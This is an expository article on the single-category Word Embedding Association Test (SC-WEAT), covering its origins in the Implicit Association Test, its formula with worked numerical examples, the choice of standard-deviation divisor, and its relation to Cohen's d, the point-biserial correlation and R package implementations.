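# The single-target Word Embedding Association Test (SC-WEAT) and its effect size

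## What the test measures and where it came from

The Single-Category Word Embedding Association Test (SC-WEAT) measures how much closer one item, the target, lies to one list of words than to another in a word embedding, which represents the meanings of words as vectors (lists of numbers). A typical use is to test whether the vector for "nurse" lies closer to female words than to male words, and by how much. Researchers have applied the test to names, ordinary vocabulary and, in later versions, photographs. It derives from a statistic that compares four lists of words at once, which in turn derives from a psychological experiment that times people's reactions.

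### Words as vectors

A word embedding assigns each word a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a point in a space of many dimensions. An algorithm computes the numbers from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), which introduced the score, used an embedding called GloVe. GloVe's makers had computed it from a web crawl containing 840 billion tokens (roughly, words). Each of 2.2 million distinct tokens has a vector of 300 numbers, derived from counts of the other words found near it in a ten-word window. If people write "nurse" in much the same contexts as "she" and "her", the vectors end up near one another, even though nobody tells the algorithm that most nurses are women.

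GloVe is a static embedding, so a word has one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. This restricts what can serve as a target. In their 2016 preprint, Caliskan and colleagues point out that the name "Will" and the English word "will" can interfere with each other, since the embedding combines all uses of a token into a single vector. Phrases have no vector, so they had to shorten "chemical engineer" to "engineer". A word's score also depends on the embedding. When they repeated the work with word2vec, another algorithm, on a Google News corpus, the gender scores of occupation words correlated at 0.88 with those from GloVe.

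To say how near two vectors are, the test uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For a vector p made up of the numbers p₁, p₂ and so on, and a vector q made up of q₁, q₂ and so on, it is

$$\cos(p, q) = \frac{p_1 q_1 + p_2 q_2 + \dots}{\sqrt{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots} \; \sqrt{q_1^2 + q_2^2 + \dots}}$$

The numerator multiplies each number in one vector by the matching number in the other and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

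To illustrate the calculation, suppose an invented two-dimensional embedding gives "nurse" the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, and gives four gendered words the vectors below.

| Word | Vector | Length | Cosine with "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | (5, 12) | 13 | 63/65 = 0.97 |
| she | (0, 1) | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| man | (12, 5) | 13 | 56/65 = 0.86 |
| he | (1, 0) | 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

For "woman", the numerator is 3 × 5 + 4 × 12 = 63 and the denominator is 5 × 13 = 65. Doubling the vector for "nurse" to (6, 8) would change none of the cosines, because a cosine depends only on direction. The female words have a mean cosine of 0.88 with "nurse" and the male words a mean of 0.73. The association difference is the first mean minus the second, or 0.15, so "nurse" lies closer to the female words.

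"Man" is closer to "nurse" than "she" is. A single pair of words can easily mislead, so the test averages over lists. The 2017 gender lists have eight words each: "female", "woman", "girl", "sister", "she", "her", "hers" and "daughter" in one, and "male", "man", "boy", "brother", "he", "him", "his" and "son" in the other. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, treat eight words as the minimum for a list to represent a concept.

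An association difference of 0.15 shows the direction and amount, but not whether that amount is large. SC-WEAT therefore divides the difference by the spread of the target's cosines and reports the result as an effect size. This way of reporting associations came from psychology.

### Timing people's associations

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is a computer task that infers a person's associations from how fast they sort words or pictures. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduces it with a thought experiment in which you say "hello" to male faces and "goodbye" to female faces, with male and female names appearing between the faces. The task is easy if you also say "hello" to male names and "goodbye" to female names. If the responses to the names are swapped, you will slow down or make mistakes. The difference in difficulty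 measures how strongly you associate the names with the faces.

The real procedure has five steps. In the version with flowers and insects, participants first sort flower names from insect names, using one key for the left hand and another for the right. They next sort pleasant words from unpleasant ones. In the third step they do both sorting tasks on alternate trials, with flowers and pleasant words sharing a key. In the fourth they sort flower and insect names again, with the keys swapped. In the fifth they combine the two tasks again, with insects and pleasant words sharing a key. Some participants do the two combined tasks in the opposite order. The experimenters compare response times in the two combined tasks.

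Thirty-two students took this test in the first experiment, with 25 words in each category. Greenwald and his co-authors counted any response faster than 300 milliseconds as 300 and any slower than 3,000 as 3,000, then took logarithms so that a few lapses of attention would not distort the averages. Dividing the difference between two such averages by a standard deviation gives an effect size called Cohen's d. It was 1.35 for flowers and insects, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.

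The Implicit Association Test was attractive because it might detect associations that people would rather not admit to. Psychologists still dispute whether it does. Some hold that slow responses reflect the awkwardness of the sorting task as much as any hidden attitude.

The IAT's more relevant limitation here is that it always compares two targets. A person who loves flowers and has no feelings about insects could get the same result as a person who is indifferent to flowers and loathes insects. Likewise, an IAT on George W. Bush and John Kerry, of the kind used in *Single category and comparative measures of implicit social cognition* (2006), can show which candidate a participant associates more with pleasant words, but not whether the participant thinks well of either. The Single-Category IAT (SC-IAT), which Karpinski and Steinman described in *The single category implicit association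 test* (2006), removes the second target. Participants sort items from one category along with pleasant and unpleasant words. The category shares a key with the pleasant words in one block and with the unpleasant words in another, and the experimenters again compare speeds. Karpinski and Steinman tested it on soda brands, self-esteem and racial attitudes. *Intentional Faking of the Single Category Implicit Association Test*, which measured anxiety, notes that the design is also convenient when a natural opposite is hard to find.

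The SC-IAT drops the IAT's second target but keeps both attributes, pleasant and unpleasant, so its result is still a comparison between them. The same is true of SC-WEAT, so a target can score near zero because it is close to both attribute word lists or because it is close to neither.

### Four lists of words

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan carried the IAT over to embeddings by letting cosine similarity stand in for reaction time: where a person would be quick to pair two words, their vectors should form a small angle. The resulting Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For any word w, the association difference is

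$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(\vec{w}, \vec{a}) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(\vec{w}, \vec{b})$$

and the effect size of the whole test is

$$\frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma_{X \cup Y}}$$

where the two terms on top are the average association differences of the words in X and in Y, and the term below is the standard deviation of the association differences of all the target words together.

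With flowers as X, insects as Y, and pleasant and unpleasant words as A and B, each flower and each insect has its own association difference. The effect size is the average for flowers minus the average for insects, divided by the standard deviation of the association differences across all fifty targets. The effect size was 1.50, compared with 1.35 for Greenwald's students. WEAT also yields a p-value, but researchers most often use the effect size, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023).

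This formula can't be used to answer the question about "nurse". If "nurse" is the only word in X and Y is empty, there is nothing to subtract in the numerator, and the denominator is the standard deviation of a single number, which is zero or undefined. Adding one comparison word doesn't solve the problem. If X contains only "nurse" and Y only "engineer", the numerator is the difference between two numbers, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the same two numbers, which is always a fixed fraction of the size of that difference. The difference therefore cancels, and unless the two words tie exactly, the effect size is 2 or −2 for any embedding (1.41 or −1.41 if the software uses the sample formula for the standard deviation), so only its sign is informative.

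Larger sets fix the arithmetic problem, but the result still describes X relative to Y. If both sets lean towards female words and X leans further, X comes out as the female set and Y, by implication, as the male one. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that the effect size can differ from zero even when each target set, taken by itself, is unbiased with respect to the attributes. In its example, with "masculine" and "feminine" as the only attribute words, "door" comes out as significantly more male than "curtain". Measuring the association of "door" by itself requires a score for a single target.

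### One score under several names

The 2017 paper already included such a score, as part of what Caliskan and colleagues called the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). They used it to test whether embeddings capture facts about the world, rather than to detect bias. They took a list of words, each with a known numerical property. For example, the words could be fifty occupations, including "nurse", and the property the percentage of workers in each who are women. They computed a normalized association score for each word, then used linear regression to see whether the scores predicted the property. Strictly, SC-WEAT is only the score, while WEFAT also includes the table of facts and the regression.

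The notation in that paper has probably caused some confusion. The symbol s(w, A, B) means the plain association difference in the description of WEAT but, a page later, means that difference divided by a standard deviation in the description of WEFAT. *Artificial Intelligence, Bias, and Ethics* (Caliskan, 2023) describes SC-WEAT as a fundamental component of WEAT, which is true of the association difference but not of the final score. Averaging the SC-WEAT scores of several flowers and several insects will not reproduce the WEAT effect size, because each word's association difference has already been divided by a different standard deviation.

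The link with the single-category IAT came later. The main text of the 2017 paper cites the IAT but no single-category version of it. A year later, *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) referred to single-category IATs when it split a WEAT with several groups into "single-group WEATs". These pair one group of targets with one group of attributes, so they are related to SC-WEAT but are not the same measure. In *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, Toney and Caliskan (2021) treated WEFAT and the single-category WEAT as the same test, noted the resemblance to single-category tests in people, and replaced the male and female lists with pleasant and unpleasant words. In that form the score measures valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a word is, and computing it requires no table of facts. In 2022 Caliskan and her co-authors wrote that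 SC-WEAT "builds from the same logic" as the SC-IAT, which is a fair description of the design but slightly simplifies the history.

Researchers dropped "Word" from the test's name when they applied it to images as well as text. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, tested models that represent images and text in one shared space. One of their targets was the phrase "a photo of someone who is patriotic", and the attribute sets were photographs of White faces and of Asian, Black or Latina/o faces. They used the names EAT and SC-EAT, for (Single-Category) Embedding Association Test, because the test is not confined to language. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, also use SC-EAT in reverse, with a photograph of a face as the target and positive and negative words as the attributes.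 They credit the test to the 2017 paper.

R packages also use different names for the test. PsychWordVec runs what it labels SC-WEAT when the user supplies one set of targets instead of two. Another package, sweater, lists the 2017 score as the "Normalized Association Score", according to its entry on ecosyste.ms. Papers that use the names WEFAT, SC-WEAT, SC-EAT or normalized association score may therefore report the same measure, which readers can check by comparing the formulas.

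### Words, not people

The IAT and the computing tests derived from it both report an effect size called d. In the paper that made it possible to compare the two, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan warned that their p-values and effect sizes do not have the same interpretation as those of the IAT, because the "subjects" in their experiments "are words, not people". They repeated the warning next to the table that lists the human and machine results side by side.

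One row of that table shows how ignoring them can mislead a reader. For men's and women's names paired with career and family words, an online IAT with about 39,000 participants gave an effect size of 0.72, and WEAT, with eight names of each kind, gave 1.81. The IAT figure measures a difference in human response times relative to the variation in those times, while the WEAT figure measures a difference between two groups of eight names relative to the variation among all sixteen. The WEAT figure rises when the names within each group behave more alike, even if no one's attitudes change. The two figures therefore don't show that the embedding contains the stereotype two and a half times as strongly as the public holds it.

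Sample size also means something different in the SC-WEAT than in a test of people. Testing more people gives a steadier estimate of what people in general do. A trained embedding returns the same cosines every time, so rerunning the test adds no information, and adding words to a list changes the concept the list represents.

In SC-WEAT, the variation is measured across attribute words rather than target words. Caliskan's 2023 overview reports that "scientist" is associated with men in GloVe with an effect size of 0.80. The variation used to calculate that figure is the spread of the cosines between "scientist" and the individual words on the male and female lists. Choosing different gendered words could raise or lower the effect size, which does not measure how many people think of scientists as men.

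## How the score for one target is calculated

SC-WEAT turns a target's cosines with two lists of attribute words into a single number. For a target w and attribute sets A and B, the effect size (ES) is

$$ES(w, A, B) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(\vec{w}, \vec{a}) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(\vec{w}, \vec{b})}{\operatorname{std-dev}_{x \in A \cup B} \cos(\vec{w}, \vec{x})}$$

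The score is the association difference divided by the inclusive standard deviation, which measures how far all the target's cosines, pooled across both lists, typically lie from their common average. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), the preprint of the 2017 paper, already contained this formula. *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models* (Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo) applies it unchanged to recent embedding models from OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

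The association difference is divided by the standard deviation because cosines have no natural unit. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concede that similarities between word vectors "notoriously lack any intuitive interpretation", and a gap of 0.10 may be wide in one embedding and narrow in another. Dividing by the standard deviation expresses the gap relative to the target's own variation but discards its absolute size. If a second word's cosines were half as far apart, its association difference and standard deviation would both halve, and its score would stay the same. A high score means that the cosines for the two attribute sets overlap little, though the gap between them may be small.

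A positive score means the target is closer to A, and a negative score means it is closer to B. Swapping the lists reverses the sign but does not change the magnitude. Researchers choose the order, so readers need to know which list came first to interpret the sign. Chuthamsatid and colleagues put the female words first, so "nurse" scores above zero if it is closer to those words. The example in the manual for PsychWordVec, an R package, puts the male words first, which would give "nurse" a negative score in the same case. The order can also change within one study. In the racial comparisons by Chuthamsatid and colleagues, the Asian list comes second when compared with the White list but first when compared with the Black list.

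### A worked example

Suppose lists A and B have eight words each. The target's cosine is 0.30 with four of the A words, 0.26 with two and 0.34 with two. Its cosine is 0.20 with four of the B words, 0.24 with two and 0.16 with two. The means are 0.30 and 0.20, so the association difference is 0.10.

The average of all sixteen cosines is 0.25. The first step in calculating the standard deviation is to square each cosine's distance from 0.25 and add up the squares.

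| Cosine | List | Number of words | Distance from 0.25 | Squared distance | Total for these words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | A | 2 | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 0.0162 |
| 0.30 | A | 4 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 0.26 | A | 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.24 | B | 2 | −0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.20 | B | 4 | −0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 0.16 | B | 2 | −0.09 | 0.0081 | 0.0162 |

The squares add up to 0.0528. Dividing by the number of cosines, 16, gives a variance of 0.0033. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.0574, and 0.10 divided by 0.0574 is 1.74.

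The eight cosines of exactly 0.30 or 0.20 equal their own list's average, so they contribute 0.0200 to the total only because the two lists have different averages. Cohen's d measures each cosine against its own list's average, so these eight would add nothing to its denominator.

### Dividing by N or by N minus 1

Many programs divide the sum of squares by one less than the number of values, here 15. Statisticians use this correction to estimate the spread of a larger population from a sample. The variance becomes 0.00352, the standard deviation 0.0593 and the score 1.69. Both results are SC-WEAT scores, because the published formula has only "std-dev" in the denominator and does not specify which standard deviation to use.

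The two versions differ by a factor of √((N − 1)/N), where N is the number of attribute words in both lists together. The N − 1 version is about 3% lower with sixteen words and 1% lower with fifty. For a fixed pair of lists the factor is the same for every target, so the choice can't change a score's sign or reorder the targets, but it can move a word across a threshold. For example, Chuthamsatid and colleagues count a score of 0.80 or more as large, and with sixteen attribute words, a target that scores 0.81 with N scores 0.78 with N − 1.

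In practice, whether the standard deviation is calculated with N or N − 1 depends on the programming language. R's standard-deviation function, which both R packages use, divides by N − 1. In sweater, the function for a single target, documented as *Calculate Normalized Association Score*, subtracts one mean from the other and divides by R's standard deviation of all the cosines. NumPy, the usual numerical library in Python, divides by N by default. Two people who follow the same paper in different languages will therefore get slightly different scores.

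The evidence suggests that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues divided by N − 1, at least for the four-list test. They give that test's maximum as 2.0, which is possible only with division by N, but they report an effect size of 1.06 for mathematics and arts words paired with male and female words. The PsychWordVec manual includes a repeat of this test with a subset of vectors that, according to the documentation in sweater's *R/sweater.R*, come from the embedding used in 2017. The result is 1.055 with division by N − 1, whereas division by N would have given 1.09 with the test's sixteen target words.

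In *R/sweater.R*, the four-list function switches from the inclusive standard deviation to the pooled one when the two target lists have unequal lengths. The single-target function always uses the inclusive one, so the two tests can use different standard deviations.

### The numerator as a projection

The association difference summarizes many separate comparisons, sixteen in the example above, and it is also a single comparison between the target and one direction in the embedding space.

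Scale every vector to length one, and write the result with a hat. The cosine of two such vectors is their dot product: multiply the matching numbers and add up the products. The average of several dot products with the same vector equals one dot product with the average, so

$$\operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(\vec{w}, \vec{a}) = \hat{w} \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \hat{a}$$

The same holds for B. Subtracting one from the other gives

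$$\text{association difference} = \hat{w} \cdot g, \qquad g = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \hat{a} - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \hat{b}$$

The vector g runs from the average B word to the average A word, and the numerator measures how far the target extends along it. (In strict geometry the length of the projection is ŵ · g divided by the length of g. That length is the same for every target, so the numerator is the projection times a constant.)

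In the invented two-dimensional embedding, "nurse" is at (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one. After the same scaling, the female words "woman" and "she" average (0.19, 0.96), and the male words "man" and "he" average (0.96, 0.19). Subtracting the male average from the female average gives g = (−0.77, 0.77). The dot product of g and the scaled "nurse" is −0.77 × 0.6 + 0.77 × 0.8, or 0.15, which matches the result of subtracting the average male cosine from the average female cosine.

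This makes the numerator quick to compute for a whole vocabulary, since g needs computing only once. The direction g captures whatever distinguishes the A words from the B words on average, which may include more than the concept the researcher had in mind. A target at right angles to g has an association difference of zero, whatever else the word means.

Zero is also not necessarily a neutral point. Averaged over a vocabulary, the association difference is the dot product of g with the average word vector. If that dot product is negative, most words are likely to score closer to B, whatever they mean. Chuthamsatid and colleagues scored the same 100,000 frequent words against the same gender lists in five models. In Microsoft's model, 86% of the words leaned male, while in OpenAI's, 63% leaned female. A shift of the whole vocabulary relative to g could produce such a reversal even if the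 two models ordered the words similarly, so sign counts alone can't be used to distinguish a shift from a difference in ordering.

PsychWordVec also offers an alternative to SC-WEAT, the relative norm distance, which uses the same averages. It is the straight-line distance from the target to the average A vector minus the distance to the average B vector, so a negative result means the target is closer to A. Squaring the two distances before subtracting gives −2 times the association difference plus a constant. The constant is zero when the two average vectors have equal length, but not when the words in one list point in more similar directions than the words in the other. In that case, a target near the middle can fall on the A side by one measure and on the B side by the other.

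The denominator of SC-WEAT can't be calculated from g alone, because it depends on how much the target's cosines with the individual attribute words vary. A second target could have the same means as in the worked example, 0.30 and 0.20, but cosines that lie twice as far from those means. Its projection on g would be the same, but its score would be 1.32 instead of 1.74 (dividing by N). Ranking words by association difference may therefore give a different order from ranking them by SC-WEAT.

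### Why at least eight words

Caliskan and colleagues require at least eight words in each list so that it is a "satisfactory statistical representation" of its concept, citing Toney and Caliskan's work on valence. They also require the two lists to be the same size.

It makes sense to use several words in each list because a single pair can mislead. One word per list would also make the SC-WEAT score useless as a measure of strength, since with only two cosines, every target whose cosines differ would get a score of the same size. The same happens in the four-list test with one target on each side.

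The case for eight in particular is weaker. If the words on a list are a random sample of all the words that could stand for the concept, the error in their average shrinks with the square root of their number. Eight words give half the error of two, and thirty-two give half the error of eight, but there is no threshold at eight. The number may come more from psychology than from statistics, since Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took their word lists, including the eight-word gender lists, from the experiments with people that they were replicating.

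A list can also have enough words and still have the wrong ones. For race, Chuthamsatid and colleagues used lists of ten words generated by ChatGPT, well above the minimum. The White list consists of "White", "Caucasian", "European" and seven nationalities, including "Australian" and "Canadian". The Black list includes "Congolese", "Haitian" and "Kenyan". The direction g between these lists probably reflects how people write about richer and poorer countries as well as how they write about race. Adding more nationalities would make the averages steadier but would not separate these two influences.

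### One name, two calculations

So far the target has been one item. But "single category" can also suggest a whole set of targets, such as occupations, and researchers have used the same name for a score that describes the set. That calculation starts with the association difference s(w, A, B) of each target w in a set W, and then divides the mean of these differences by their standard deviation:

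$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{w \in W} s(w, A, B)}{\operatorname{std-dev}_{w \in W} s(w, A, B)}$$

This is a one-sample effect size, the kind psychologists use to ask whether a group's average differs from zero. It divides by the spread across targets, whereas the single-target SC-WEAT divides by the spread across attribute words. The one-sample effect size has no upper limit, because the targets' scores can be arbitrarily close together while their average stays well away from zero.

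The table compares the one-sample effect size with a plain average of the targets' individual SC-WEAT scores. Within each attribute list, every target's similarities have the same spread as in the worked example, and all standard deviations are calculated with N − 1 in the denominator.

| Association differences of the targets | Average of their SC-WEAT scores | One-sample effect size |
|---|---|---|
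| 0.10 | 1.69 | undefined |
| 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 | 1.67 | 5.0 |
| 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 | 1.68 | 10.0 |
| 0.009, 0.010, 0.011 | 0.34 | 10.0 |

Moving the three targets slightly closer together doubles the one-sample effect size but barely changes the average SC-WEAT score. In the last row, the association differences are a tenth of those in the row above, but the one-sample effect size is still 10. This effect size measures how consistently the targets are associated with the same attribute set, so small but uniform differences produce a very large value. Its values are therefore not comparable to ordinary SC-WEAT scores.

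When the user supplies only one target set, the function `test_WEAT` in PsychWordVec (*R/01-basic.R*) first scales all vectors to length one. For each target word, it then divides the word's association difference by the standard deviation of that word's cosines with both attribute lists together. This is the single-item SC-WEAT score, with N − 1 in the standard deviation. The function reports the average of these scores over the target set as the effect size, without dividing by the spread across targets. A user who enters only "nurse" therefore gets the SC-WEAT score of "nurse", while a user who enters several words gets the kind of average in the table's middle column. The code dates from spring 2025, and the change log of PsychWordVec (2025), which runs to November of that year, lists no later change to the calculation.

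The function's `pooled.sd` option sets which standard deviation is used, but it applies only when there are two target sets, so changing it has no effect on SC-WEAT.

Averaging can hide differences between the target words. The example in the PsychWordVec manual has 21 occupations, from "architect" to "nurse". Scores for male-leaning and female-leaning occupations offset each other in the average, so a result near zero could come from 21 neutral words or from two strongly gendered groups. The output lists each occupation's score in a separate table.

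With one target set, PsychWordVec calculates the p-value beside the average using a permutation function in *R/00-utils.R*. The function gives each target's association difference a random plus or minus sign, averages the results, and repeats this 10,000 times by default. The two-sided p-value is the share of these averages that lie further from zero than the observed average. This tests whether the targets lean consistently in one direction, which the one-sample effect size also measures. It doesn't test whether any one target distinguishes A from B. With a single target, a random sign can only leave a difference of 0.10 unchanged or turn it into −0.10, and neither is further from zero than the original. The package therefore prints a two-sided p-value of zero for any lone word, such as "nurse", even if its association difference is negligible.

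## How the effect size differs from Cohen's d

Caliskan and colleagues report SC-WEAT scores in units of Cohen's d and use its customary thresholds to classify word associations as small, medium or large, but the two statistics are different. The sixteen cosines in the worked example give an SC-WEAT score of 1.74 and a Cohen's d of 3.31. Both statistics divide the same association difference, 0.10, by a standard deviation, but SC-WEAT uses the inclusive standard deviation and Cohen's d uses the pooled one. This choice has little effect on the score when associations are weak but a large effect when they are strong. It also gives SC-WEAT a maximum value, which Cohen's d does not have.

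### Cohen's d and its benchmarks

The pooled standard deviation measures how far the members of a group typically lie from the average of their own group. To calculate it for two attribute lists, take each cosine's distance from its own list's average, square the distances and add them up. If SS stands for that sum of squares in each list, and N for the number of words in both lists together, then

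$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(\vec{w}, \vec{a}) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(\vec{w}, \vec{b})}{\sqrt{(SS_A + SS_B)/(N - 2)}}$$

In the worked example, four of the eight cosines in each list equal the list's average and the other four differ from it by 0.04. The squared deviations sum to 4 × 0.0016 = 0.0064 in each list and 0.0128 across both. Dividing 0.0128 by 14 and taking the square root gives 0.0302, and 0.10 divided by 0.0302 is 3.31.

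Dividing by N instead of N − 2 gives 3.54. In *When Effect Sizes Disagree* (2006), McGrath and Meyer use d for the version with N and g for the version with N − 2, though they show that textbooks use these letters in several conflicting ways. The formulas below use d for the version with N because it makes the algebra simplest.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed 0.2 as a small value of d, 0.5 as a medium one and 0.8 as a large one. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a d of 0.8 means that the average member of the higher group exceeds about 79% of the lower group. At 0.2 the figure is 58%, compared with 50% when the groups have the same average. In a passage that McGrath and Meyer quote, Cohen cautioned that these labels are relative to the area of behavioral science, and even to the particular research method, and that there is "a certain risk inherent in offering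 conventional operational definitions".

### How the gap enters the denominator

The inclusive standard deviation also picks up the gap between the lists, and a short derivation shows by how much.

Let p be the share of the attribute words that are in A, q the share in B, and Δ the association difference. The average of all the cosines lies between the two list averages, at a distance of qΔ from the average of A and pΔ from the average of B. (With equal lists it lies halfway, at Δ/2 from each.) Each A cosine's distance from the overall average is thus its distance from A's own average plus qΔ. When these distances are squared and averaged over the list, the cross terms cancel, because distances from a list's own average always add up to zero. What remains is the variance within A plus q²Δ². For B, the same steps give the variance within B plus p²Δ². Weighting each list by its share of the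 words gives

$$\text{total variance} = \text{within-set variance} + p q^2 \Delta^2 + q p^2 \Delta^2 = \text{within-set variance} + pq\Delta^2$$

The last step works because p and q add up to 1.

In the worked example, the within-set variance is 0.0128/16 = 0.0008, and the gap between the two set means adds 0.25 × 0.10² = 0.0025. The total variance is 0.0033, so the score is 0.10/√0.0033 = 1.74. About three-quarters of the variance in SC-WEAT's denominator therefore comes from the same gap that forms the numerator.

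Writing S for the pooled standard deviation (with N), the SC-WEAT effect size is

$$ES = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{S^2 + pq\Delta^2}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1 + pq\,d^2}}$$

The second form comes from dividing top and bottom by S. When the lists are the same size, pq is one quarter, and the conversion in each direction is

$$ES = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1 + d^2/4}} \qquad\qquad d = \frac{ES}{\sqrt{1 - ES^2/4}}$$

| Cohen's d | SC-WEAT effect size | Point-biserial correlation | Share of variance due to the gap between lists |
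|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 14% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.79 | 0.89 | 80% |

The two measures are practically interchangeable up to a d of about 0.5. They differ by 7% at 0.8, and the difference grows quickly after that. Doubling d from 2 to 4 adds only 0.38 to the SC-WEAT score, because in that range a larger difference between the means increases the denominator almost as fast as the numerator.

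Cohen's d has no upper limit, but the SC-WEAT effect size cannot exceed 2 when the two attribute lists are the same length. The limit is higher for lists of unequal length. With equal lists, the score reaches 2 only if the target has the same cosine with every A word and a different cosine, shared by every B word, so that all the variance comes from the difference between the lists. Software that divides by N − 1 when computing the variance has a slightly lower limit, 1.94 for sixteen attribute words in total.

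If Cohen's d has the usual N − 2 divisor, the conversion also needs a small correction, which is to multiply d by √(N/(N − 2)) before applying the formula. This raises d by 7% with sixteen words and by 2% with fifty. In the worked example, d rises from 3.31 to 3.54, and the formula then gives 1.74. With short lists, the correction offsets part of the difference between the two measures. At sixteen words, a conventional Cohen's d of 0.80 corresponds to an SC-WEAT score of 0.79 with a divisor of N and 0.76 with N − 1.

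The choice of divisor matters much more near the ceiling, where scores lie so close together that rounding and programming conventions can shift the corresponding d by a whole unit. The four-list WEAT also divides by an inclusive standard deviation, so the same algebra applies to it. Its effect size of 1.50 for flowers and insects converts to a Cohen's d of about 2.3 with either divisor. Its effect size of 1.81 for names with career and family words converts to 4.3 if Caliskan-Islam and colleagues divided by N, and to 5.3 if they divided by N − 1.

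Two consecutive footnotes in their preprint contain a hint of the mismatch. The first identifies the IAT's effect size as Cohen's d, which has no maximum, and the second gives the maximum of WEAT's effect size as 2.0.

### The score as a correlation

SC-WEAT has a simpler relation to another statistic. The point-biserial correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient for the case where one of the two variables has only two values. Here, one variable is the list (say, 1 for A and 0 for B) and the other is the cosine. McGrath and Meyer give the formula as the difference between the means, divided by the standard deviation of all the values together and multiplied by √(pq). The first two parts of that recipe are the SC-WEAT score, so

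$$ES = \frac{r}{\sqrt{pq}}$$

and with equal lists the score is exactly 2r. The limit of 2 is the familiar limit of 1 on a correlation, doubled. In the worked example r is 0.87.

This means the score can be interpreted without benchmarks. The square of r is the share of the variance in the target's cosines that is explained by the difference between the lists. For a score of 0.80, that share is 16%, and the other 84% is variance among words on the same list, such as between "she" and "daughter" or between "he" and "son". For a score of 1.74, the share is 76%.

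Even perfect separation usually produces a score below the ceiling of 2. In the worked example, the lowest A cosine is 0.26 and the highest B cosine is 0.24, so every A word is closer to the target than every B word, yet the score is only 1.74. McGrath and Meyer cite a result that the point-biserial correlation cannot exceed 0.79 when the numerical variable follows a bell curve. The effect size is about double the correlation, so a target whose sixteen cosines together roughly followed a bell curve would score around 1.6 even if the eight highest all belonged to A. A much higher score requires the cosines to form two clusters with a gap between them. It would therefore be a mistake to read 1.6 as 80% of the strongest possible association.

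For a fixed pair of lists, SC-WEAT, r and Cohen's d all put the targets in the same order, because each rises whenever the others do. A study that only ranks occupations, or uses rank correlations, gets the same result with any of them. Averages and linear regressions depend on the choice. If two targets have d values of 0.5 and 4, their average d is 2.25, which converts to an SC-WEAT score of 1.49, but their average SC-WEAT score is 1.14. The points in WEFAT's regression could lie closer to a line with one version than with the other. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues report the regression only for the inclusive version.

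Cohen's benchmarks for d and r, as commonly cited, also do not match. A large correlation is 0.50, but a large d, 0.8, corresponds to an r of only 0.37. McGrath and Meyer attribute the discrepancy to Cohen having meant his correlation benchmarks for the biserial correlation, a rarely used statistic that assumes a continuous variable underlies the two categories. An SC-WEAT score of 0.80, which is a correlation of 0.40, is therefore large by the benchmark for d but not by the one usually cited for r, which would require a score of 1.00.

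### The IAT's own capped score

The Implicit Association Test uses the same kind of denominator. In *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003) replaced the 1998 scoring with D, which is the difference between a participant's average response times in the two combined tasks, divided by the standard deviation of all that participant's response times in both. They explain that Cohen's d instead uses the pooled within-task standard deviation, and that they chose a capital letter to mark both the similarity and the difference. With equal numbers of trials in the two tasks, D must lie between −2 and 2, for the same reason the SC-WEAT effect size must.

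SC-WEAT's arithmetic resembles one person's D score more than the Cohen's d that the 2016 preprint mentions. The participant corresponds to the target, the two tasks to the two attribute lists, and response times to cosines. It is unclear whether Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had D in mind. They describe WEAT's effect size as a normalized measure of how separated two distributions are, but don't explain why they normalized it by the inclusive standard deviation.

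Greenwald and colleagues preferred D for practical reasons. Slow responders tend to show larger differences between the two tasks just because they are slow. The researchers tested several scoring methods on data from a public website, including an IAT on George W. Bush and Al Gore from around the 2000 election. They compared the slowest and fastest twentieths of the 5,202 participants who strongly supported one of the candidates. Measured by the plain difference in average response times, the slow group's preference for its own candidate looked six times as strong as the fast group's. Measured by D, it looked 1.4 times as strong. D also correlated most highly with what participants said about the candidates.

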